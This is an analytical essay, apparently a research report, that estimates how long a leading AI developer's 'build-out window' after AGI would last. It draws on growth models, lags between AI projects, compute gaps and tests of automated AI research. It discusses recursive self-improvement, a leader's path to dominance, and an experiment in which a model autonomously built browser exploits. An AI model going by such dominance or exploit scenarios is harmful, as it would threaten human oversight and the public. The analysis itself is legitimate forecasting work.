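These rates apply to an economy already built for growth, with 16 times the share of machinery that the US economy has now and 11 times the share of basic metals. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy to that one. Binder imagines a planner who keeps people's consumption at today's level and puts everything else into growth. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities take much longer, and he uses them as a proxy for the whole economy because everything needs energy. If people save half of total output and new capital takes six months to enter service, utilities double after 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later.

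The first doubling, at about 17 per cent a year, would be fast but not far beyond precedent. China's electricity production grew by about 14 per cent a year from 2004 to 2007, according to a comment on *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*. The second doubling, at about 35 per cent a year, would be much faster than that.

Binder's planner controls a whole national economy, which the leading AI developer would not. He also gives a simpler calculation that fits a single company better. Investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they put in 13 per cent, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, about $29 billion a year for the US, it takes about twelve. A rich company could afford that alone, so the leader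 could in principle build an economy as large as America's without investment from the rest of the country, but it would take about seven years longer. A leader in a hurry therefore has good reason to let others invest, and they would then own much of what got built.

### Economists who expect no such acceleration

An economy that doubles every year grows by 100 per cent a year, and the economist Benjamin Jones considered even 30 per cent very unlikely when he reviewed a 2021 report by Davidson. He argues in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* that growth is limited by the things an economy does badly. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine. Yet farming has shrunk from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on things that machines hadn't improved.

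This is a good argument about GDP and living standards, but a weaker one against the build-out window. A drone is as useful in a war when it costs $50 as when it costs $5,000. Binder measures physical output for this reason, and he accepts that babysitting would become expensive compared with manufactured goods.

Jones's other objections are harder to dismiss. He doubts that AI will automate every task, and points out that doubling productivity every two and a half years would mean constantly scrapping equipment whose owners would lobby to protect it. Binder replies to the first objection that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that those workers could learn the remaining task, which is doubtful if it's something like maintaining chip-making machines.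 An economy twenty times as large as today's could make the leader dominant, but the leader would still depend on the people doing that task, who could stop production by going on strike.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether full automation will happen at all. Binder regards the usual forecasts of a few extra percentage points of growth as implicit predictions that it won't. That is a fair reading of forecasts based on the AI of a few years ago, but some people expect very capable AI and still reject explosive growth. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and much faster technological progress, but economic growth orders of magnitude below enthusiasts' forecasts. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible but thinks he has said very little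 about how likely it is. The growth rates are best read as what physical production would allow if people and governments cooperated.

### Would the doublings get faster?

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and an experience curve describes how fast. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can turn out twice as many, so the robot stock grows twice as fast. Forethought collected estimates of how many times production has to double before costs halve. The figure is three for the economy as a whole, one to ten for chemicals and two to ten for energy. Computer chips under Moore's law were an exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling. The investment firm ARK Invest estimates one doubling for robots but doesn't publish its data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

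Some of the acceleration wouldn't need new technology. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that a robot economy could double in four to eight months by choosing better among methods people already know. It could do without offices, and it could build cheap machines that wear out quickly, since building a machine to last thirty years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. It could also return to older methods, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needed many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. That would be an advantage once labour is nearly free.

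Delays would matter more as growth sped up. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, and each new unit takes τ years to enter service. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a·e^(−gτ)

If a is 2, capital doubles in 4.2 months with no delay and in 7.3 months with a six-month delay. If costs then halve, a rises to 4, and the doubling time with the same delay falls to 4.9 months. That is a cut of a third, not the half assumed in the experience-curve argument. To keep halving the doubling time, builders would have to keep halving construction times as well as costs.

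Learning could also be uneven. Forethought admits that if one kind of capital, such as power stations, improved more slowly than robots, it could hold everything else back. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest constraint with current technology, because a solar power system takes about 1.6 years to produce enough energy to replace itself. Binder thinks light, short-lived solar panels could eventually cut energy's doubling time to weeks, but his design assumes decades of engineering progress. AI might do the thinking quickly, but Jones's point about experiments applies to the rest, since a new panel still has to be left out in the weather to find out how long it lasts.

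Forethought uses biology to estimate the fastest that robots could ever double their numbers. Rats can double theirs in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so it puts the limit at days or weeks.

### Adding up the window

The build-out window is the construction delay before the first automated factories open, d, plus the time each doubling takes until the owner has enough:

W = d + T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

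The number of doublings, n, depends on how much growth the owner needs. A thousandfold increase takes about ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If every doubling takes a year, the increase takes ten years. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, which matches the experience curve for the whole economy, the increase takes 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125, or about 5.4 years. If the doubling time halves after every doubling, the increase takes about two years.

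The last case is too fast to be realistic, because its tenth doubling would take 17 hours. If no doubling could be shorter than the rat's six-week doubling time, the doublings would take 2.6 years in total.

A smaller target can make the window much shorter. The table gives the total time in years for all the doublings, before adding d.

| Increase needed | Doublings | Doubling time stays at one year | Halves every three doublings | Halves every doubling |
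|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 32 times | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 10 | 5.4 | 2 |

A fourfold increase might be enough for dominance. A country that made a fifth of the world's goods would then produce as much as all other countries combined, if their output stayed the same. Independence requires more growth. If ten million robots each did the work of six people, five doublings would give 320 million robots, enough to replace about 1.9 billion manual workers. A thousandfold increase from the original ten million would give ten billion, more than one for every person alive.

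Building ten million robots might take about three years, on the more hopeful estimates for human-run factories. If d is three years, the table gives windows of 4.5 to 13 years. Binder's path for electricity fits this range. The first doubling would take four years, the second two, and each later one a year. A fourfold increase would therefore take six years and a thousandfold increase 14, including construction delays.

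The choice of target matters most if growth stays steady, because it then changes the window by eight years. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the target hardly matters, and d is more than half of the total. The main question under rapid acceleration is therefore how soon the first factories open, while an estimate that assumes steady growth depends on how much physical power is considered enough.

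The energy supply would also limit how large the economy could grow. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. That is enough for between eleven and twelve doublings of the economy, or more if production becomes more energy-efficient. Demand might weaken before then. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings, and that people would also want things that cheaper production had made affordable. Once those wants were met, the main reasons to keep building at full speed would be rivalry and war.

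Regulation would lengthen d or the doubling times, or both. Binder accepts that regulation would slow the build-out but doubts it could stop it, because if one US state or country banned the robots, another could take the factories and the profits. He calls a few years of delay "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That may be true when estimating the date of the industrial explosion, but the build-out window only starts at the first AGI, so three years of waiting for permits would add three years to it. A developer in a more permissive country might then open its factories first.

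## How far apart are the leading AI projects?

If the build-out window lasts 4.5 to 13 years, a rival could reach AGI years after the first project and still arrive before it closes. In late 2026 the leading developers are weeks or months apart, but none has AGI yet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Today's lags are thus only a rough guide to the lag at AGI, and they vary a good deal with the test.

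### Open and closed models

The best-studied lag is between open-weight models and closed ones. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far an open-weight model is behind by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's newest model, Claude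 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot had unveiled the model twelve days earlier, so the lag was 52 days when measured to the unveiling. The shortest figure is the most relevant for counting AGI projects, because a developer can use its own model before releasing the weights.

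Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since Raschka's figures don't show the gap narrowing steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

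The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index built from hacking tests. In October, the best open-weight model on this index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

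The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test in which the Moonshot model matched a closed model from June.

A model half a year behind the leaders can still do serious damage. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, without human help, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

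### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

The three leading American companies, which all keep their best models closed, are closer together. The table gives each company's highest score on two general indexes.

| Index | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 |
| Epoch AI, late November 2026 | 174 | 174 | none given |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | 58 | 57 | 50 |
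| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | 65 | 62 | 60 |

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that OpenAI had drawn level by 26 November on what appears to be the same index, so OpenAI was at most 17 days behind. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 62 by 17 November, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Fable 5.2 was the first model to score at least 62, so by Raschka's method OpenAI was about eight days behind.

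Google seems to be a few weeks further back, though its position changes quickly. Its Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.1 came out on about 1 September, according to Raschka's figures. Mantell and Stewart report that Argon was released to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, so Google was either four or six weeks behind. Argon did much worse on Artificial Analysis's index in October, but three weeks later another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, had passed October's top score.

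Also, no single company leads in every field. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 at writing software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of commercially valuable work, including chip design and finance, but also found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Two companies that are equal overall could therefore be months apart in whichever skill turns out to matter most for AGI.

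Mathematics provides a more dramatic comparison. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported both that month in a post titled *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

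The episode is good evidence that both companies had AI capable of the proof by late November, but almost no evidence of which had it first or by how long. They published hours apart, but either company could have finished weeks earlier and published when it heard about the other. News that a proof existed could also have encouraged the second company to look harder. And people notice a tie like this because it is striking, while a problem that only one company can solve produces no tie to notice.

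### The United States and China

The open-weight lag is a reasonable measure of China's lag, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the policy analyst Chris McGuire called Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model of July 2026, as well as the best open-weight one. Kimi K3's successor lags by two to three months, about half as much as Amazon, so American developers aren't all near the front.

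Government tests have found China further behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*). In July, CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind.

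### Different tests, different lags

Estimates of the gap between AI projects depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The American government estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the leading models, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis's index, puts it 2.2 months behind. AISI's range for cybersecurity is four to seven months.

Public tests probably account for part of the difference, because developers can practise on published questions and the answers can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and found open-weight models eight to ten months behind on the private tests, but only four to six months behind on the public ones.

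A change to Artificial Analysis's own index had a similar effect. In late October 2026, Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, so that 60 per cent of the index relied on private questions or withheld answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version and Kimi scored 46. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, although the models had not changed.

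Kimi was also weaker in some areas than in others. It scored 67 per cent on one test of work done by typing commands into a computer, the highest of all the models. On a test of scientific research done the same way, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra. Since AGI has to do the full range of cognitive work, a developer's weakest areas may determine when it reaches AGI. The longer estimates, of six to ten months, may therefore be the better guide for followers that do well mainly on familiar tests.

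### Models that nobody outside can test

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. How much this matters depends on how long each developer waits before releasing a model. Let P be the lag between public releases, h₁ the time the leader holds its model back and h₂ the time the follower does. The real lag is

L = P + h₁ − h₂

If both projects wait equally long before release, the public lag equals the real lag. But suppose the public lag is three months, and the leader waits six months before release while the follower waits one. The real lag is then eight months. The public lag overstates the real lag when the follower is more cautious and waits longer than the leader.

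Outsiders rarely know either waiting time. The two release dates for Gemini 4 Argon imply that Google had a usable model at least 13 days before the public did, and internal testing must have started earlier. The waiting time could become much longer once a project reaches AGI. A company whose AI could do its research might prefer to keep that AI in-house, and the leader would then appear to its rivals to have stopped improving.

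### Distillation

A follower can also look closer than it is by learning from the leader's products. In a process called distillation, the follower sends the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to train several smaller ones. A follower needs only access to a rival's model to do the same, though the rival's terms of use may forbid this.

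Distillation saves the follower much of the work of discovering how to get good answers, but the follower can't start until the leader releases a model. Suppose the leader waits one month before releasing each model and the follower needs two months to distil it. The follower will stay three months behind, and its benchmark scores may make it look like a strong competitor. If the leader then keeps its AGI private for a year, the follower will be at least fourteen months behind unless it can find the methods itself.

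Benchmark scores don't show how much of today's progress depends on distillation. A developer that depends entirely on distilling the leader's models isn't independent, because if the leader withdrew those models, the developer would have only copies of what the leader could do some time ago.

### Ideas spread faster than chips

Distillation is only one way followers benefit from being behind. They can also read published research, download open-weight models, and hire the leader's staff, who know which expensive experiments failed as well as which worked. Even a competitor with none of these advantages learns from seeing a finished product that such a system can be built. Investors will fund an attempt they might have considered hopeless a year earlier, and researchers can stop arguing about whether to try.

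Computing power is much harder to copy. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 report *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

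Horinger is 7 per cent of the present size of Colossus 2 and would need 3.8 doublings to match it. New AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and at that pace Horinger would need almost three years, by a rough calculation. The best Chinese model is only about three months behind by Raschka's measure. Comparing single sites exaggerates the hardware gap, because a developer can use several data centres or rent capacity abroad. Even so, Chinese developers are much further behind in hardware than in what their models can do.

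That contrast has two possible explanations. If Chinese developers have found more efficient methods, they should stay close. If they are mostly learning from American models and papers, they will fall behind once the Americans stop releasing them. Both are probably partly true, and public scores can't show how much each contributes. In either case, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power could run only about a fourteenth as many copies of the same AGI.

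American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, are meant to preserve this difference, but smugglers evade them. Trade data suggest that $3 billion worth of chips have been smuggled to China through Malaysia, Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. Secrecy could lengthen the lag further, even if the leader did nothing to obstruct its rivals directly, because they could no longer learn from its papers, its products or news of what is possible. Automated research might also widen the gap if the leader's AI improved itself faster than its followers' AI could.

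### The first atomic bombs

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. That gap is about sixteen times as long as Kimi's lag behind Anthropic.

The bombing of Hiroshima had proved that an atomic bomb was possible, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. The stolen plans saved time on design, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build a bomb because its engineers had to find uranium and build the reactors and chemical plants that turn it into plutonium.

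AI developers today are better placed than the Soviet Union was, because most of them can buy or rent chips from the same suppliers as the leader. A follower cut off from those suppliers would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's. Even with the leader's methods, or a stolen copy of its AGI, it might need years to build enough chips to compete.

The United States had the only atomic bombs in the world for four years, until 1949, but didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. The comparison with AGI is imperfect because an AGI with a four-year lead, unlike a bomb, might design better versions of itself and build factories.

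### How many would arrive in time?

The next table counts the developers that would reach AGI inside windows of three lengths, including the leader, if today's lags held.

| Build-out window | Projects, including the leader | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 3 or 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and possibly Moonshot |
| One year | At least 8, probably 10 | Those four, plus Amazon, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax, and probably Meta and Xiaomi |
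| Five years | 10 or more | All of these, plus newcomers |

Whether Moonshot belongs in the first row depends on the date. It was within a three-month window when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, but by 3 December it was two days outside. On the harder private tests, it would probably miss the window by several months.

The one-year count depends less on the choice of test, since even the estimates of eight to ten months are under a year. *How far behind is open-source AI?* lists MiniMax, another Chinese developer, among those releasing models close behind the frontier. Meta and Xiaomi are less certain because nobody has published a comparable lag for them, but Franzen names their models among the strong ones that Kimi overtook in October. Secrecy could reduce the count considerably. If the leader held back its AGI for five months longer than its followers did, a developer that appeared eight months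 behind would really be thirteen months behind and would miss the one-year window.

Within a five-year window, companies that have no competitive model today could also reach AGI. Moonshot started in 2023 and took a little over three years to come within three months of the leader. Today's lags would then matter less than whether a newcomer can get money and chips.

Fewer of these projects would be independent. A project wouldn't count as independent if it relied on distilling the leader's models, or if the leader controlled its chips or data centres. The number of independent projects therefore depends partly on who reaches AGI first. Anthropic, for instance, rents computing power from Google, so it would be less independent if Google reached AGI first than if OpenAI did.

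## How much capability does a lead of a few months buy?

A lag of a few months can mean a small gap in capability or an enormous one, depending on how fast the leader is improving. If effective compute doubles every T months, and a follower is L months behind on the same path, the leader is ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/T)

If effective compute doubles every six months, a six-month lag is a factor of two. If progress runs four times as fast, effective compute doubles every six weeks and the same lag is a factor of sixteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes an extreme case in which AI takes over AI research while rivals are three to nine months behind. Davidson reads six months on that path as a factor of about a million, which is twenty doublings, or one every nine days.

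| Doubling time of effective compute | Gap from a three-month lag | Gap from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| Six weeks | 4 times | 16 times |
| Nine days | About 1,000 times | About 1,000,000 times |

The top row is close to what better software alone achieves today. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, doubling in efficiency every seven and a half months. Developers have also made their training runs four to five times larger each year. Counting both, a six-month lag today amounts to a factor of 3.5 to 4 in effective compute.

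A leader with sixteen times the effective compute of its follower could run sixteen times as many copies of an equally good AI, or train a better one. Figures used by Cunningham and colleagues imply that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, so a factor of sixteen adds about 18 points. Until late 2025, the best scores rose by about 15.5 points a year, according to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's data. A follower six months behind could therefore need more than a year at that earlier pace to reach the leader's current score.

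### A loop that needs no new chips

Software could improve that fast only if AI did most of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) describe a loop in which AI systems find better algorithms, which produce more capable AI systems that find the next improvements sooner. But ideas get harder to find as research goes on, so the loop accelerates only if AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty. They think past evidence suggests that it could.

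Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a condition. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return to research of about 1. At that return, effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. Each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to Epoch AI's index. If each point makes AI research about 15 per cent more productive, the 4.5 points double research productivity, and the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last. If each point raises productivity by more than that, the next doubling takes less time.

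Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate, from what engineers report about working with AI, that the actual figure is 9 per cent. At that rate, the 4.5 points raise productivity by only half. If the speed of research is proportional to effort, the next doubling takes a third longer, and the one after that takes longer still. On this estimate there is no self-sustaining acceleration yet, but they also find that the percentage has been rising.

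The need to run experiments could slow the loop even if AI researchers became very good. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If reasoning is a poor substitute for experiments, a company with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips would have most of those researchers waiting for results. Attempts to measure how well reasoning substitutes for experiments have been inconclusive.

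Eth and Davidson note that training a new system from scratch also takes months, though they think developers could find ways round this, such as accepting shorter runs. Cutting a run from three months to one reduces its total computation by two-thirds, which about 1.6 doublings of efficiency would offset. This is worthwhile when efficiency doubles every month, but not when it doubles every six months. Training time is therefore a bigger obstacle to starting an explosion than to continuing one.

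AI progress could also speed up only briefly. Suppose that half the computation used in training goes to steps that AI can't improve. Even if AI eliminated the other half, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others, especially where it can check results easily. The acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI getting much better at optimising algorithms but only a little better at designing robots or running factories. The leader's large software lead would then do little to shorten the build-out window.

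In his 2023 report, Davidson gave a chance of about 65 per cent that software alone could sustain an acceleration. He guessed that the acceleration would multiply efficiency by 100 to 1,000 before it ended.

### What happens when the leader levels off

If a follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay, the gap between them is how much the leader has grown during that delay. The gap widens when progress accelerates and shrinks when progress slows. In the table, the follower is always six months behind. The leader's effective compute doubles once in the first six months, then every three months, then every six weeks, and stops growing at month 18.

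| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| 18 | 128 | 8 | 16 times |
| 21 | 128 | 32 | 4 times |
| 24 | 128 | 128 | None |

Once the leader levels off, the gap closes after one lag, however large it was at its peak. If the leader only slowed to its original pace, the gap would return to a factor of two.

The total size of the explosion also limits the gap. If software efficiency rises a hundredfold and then stalls, a follower on the same path can't be much more than a hundred times behind, even if the whole rise takes a week. A millionfold gap therefore requires a rise that is very large as well as fast. Physical limits probably wouldn't stop the rise soon. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the feedback loops it studies could each raise effective compute by 20 to 30 orders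 of magnitude before reaching such limits. If growth levelled off early, the cause would have to be that new ideas had become harder to find or that chips were scarce, and making more chips could later ease the scarcity.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same argument to whole economies. A country that pulls far ahead eventually reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, and the others catch up unless the leader has used its temporary advantage to take something permanent, such as most of the solar system's energy and materials.

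A company would have much less time. In Forethought's example, one company alone has the best AI and owns $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. If a rival will catch up in nine months, the company has to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in time. Forethought expects physical capital to double about once a year just after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion after nine months. Forethought later added that faster doublings are more plausible if the build-out starts after a software intelligence explosion and is directed by far more capable AI.

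The levelling-off argument is weakest in assuming that the follower can repeat the leader's path at the same speed. A follower with fewer chips would take longer, and one that could copy the leader's methods might take less time. The AI Futures Project apparently expects the follower to be slower. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports that the project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted.

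### Has the loop started?

AI already does a good deal of the work of AI development. OpenAI says it has met its goal of building, by September 2026, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its target for a full automated researcher is March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is speeding up the company's development work but can't yet design and build its successor unaided.

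Deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them is the harder part to automate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this separately from coding. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. A total of 24 human experts worked under the same conditions across eight research tasks, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard.

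An AI scores 2 if it reaches the expert's final result in half the chip time. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best score has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. These scores matter for the experiment bottleneck because halving the chip time needed, by choosing experiments better, helps as much as doubling the chip's speed.

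The results look less dramatic when judged only by the quality of the final solution. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration, although the AIs have become much quicker at reaching good solutions. Real research also lacks the clear scoring that these tasks provide. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

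Of 540 solutions by AI, most used or combined published methods, some modified one, and none contained an invented component. The human experts invented nothing either, so a task that lasts 40 chip-hours may leave little room for invention.

The more efficient runs tended to combine or modify published methods more often. But Jaffe and Sherburn checked about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, including failed ones, and found no inventions there either. They think progress on the tasks has come mainly from better tuning and adaptation of known methods. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a less structured test. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

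These tests cover only eight tasks and two papers, but they suggest a plausible way the loop could stall. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* distinguishes shallow improvements, which are easy to reach, from deep ones. Its main example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One deep human contribution, a new training algorithm called Muon, cut training time by 21 per cent. AI could quickly use up the shallow improvements and then slow down if it can't find deep ones.

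The broadest and most recent test is RSI Bench, for which about 60 researchers contributed 45 tasks from all stages of AI development (Yi and Gosai 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). Each task starts from a working solution, and the AI is scored on how much of the gap between that solution and a theoretically perfect result it closes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 per cent of the gap on average. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

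Their conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages are hard to interpret without human scores. Some of the perfect results are also impossible to achieve. For instance, a language model can't predict text without error, because people's word choice is partly unpredictable. The change over time is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier.

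If the loop were already strong, overall AI progress should be speeding up. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but they still have to wait for experiments in much of their work. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Anthropic thinks that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it has seen.

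Scores on Epoch AI's index jumped when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives Anthropic's estimates of how much the trend steepened, which range from 1.9 to 4.3 times depending on where the new trend starts. The higher estimate implies 67 points a year but rests on only two months of releases. Mythos Preview scored about 161, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 seven months later. If those scores are comparable, the pace since April has been about 22 points a year, above the earlier 15.5 but far below 67.

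### How long a software takeoff might last

The AI Futures Project estimates that at full speed it would take 1.5 years to get from an automated coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model did, largely because the project now expects AI to speed up research less before then.

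In Gan's model of those 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and the AI at the end does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start would with the same chips. If quadrupling the compute also doubles the speed of research, Gan's equations imply that the leader covers 10 per cent of the distance in the first six months, 19 per cent in the next six, and 71 per cent in the last six. A follower with equal resources would be 29 per cent of the way when the leader finished if it had started six months later, and about halfway if it had started three months later.

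Both would still finish within six months of the leader. Six months is a long time if the leader can win with software alone, but it is short compared with a build-out window of 4.5 to 13 years.

TasteVal's results suggest a faster takeoff. In one set of assumptions for the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research judgment doubles with about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points. When they put their figure into the model, the share of simulations in which better judgment alone sustains an acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it extrapolates a long way from less than a year's data on eight small tasks.

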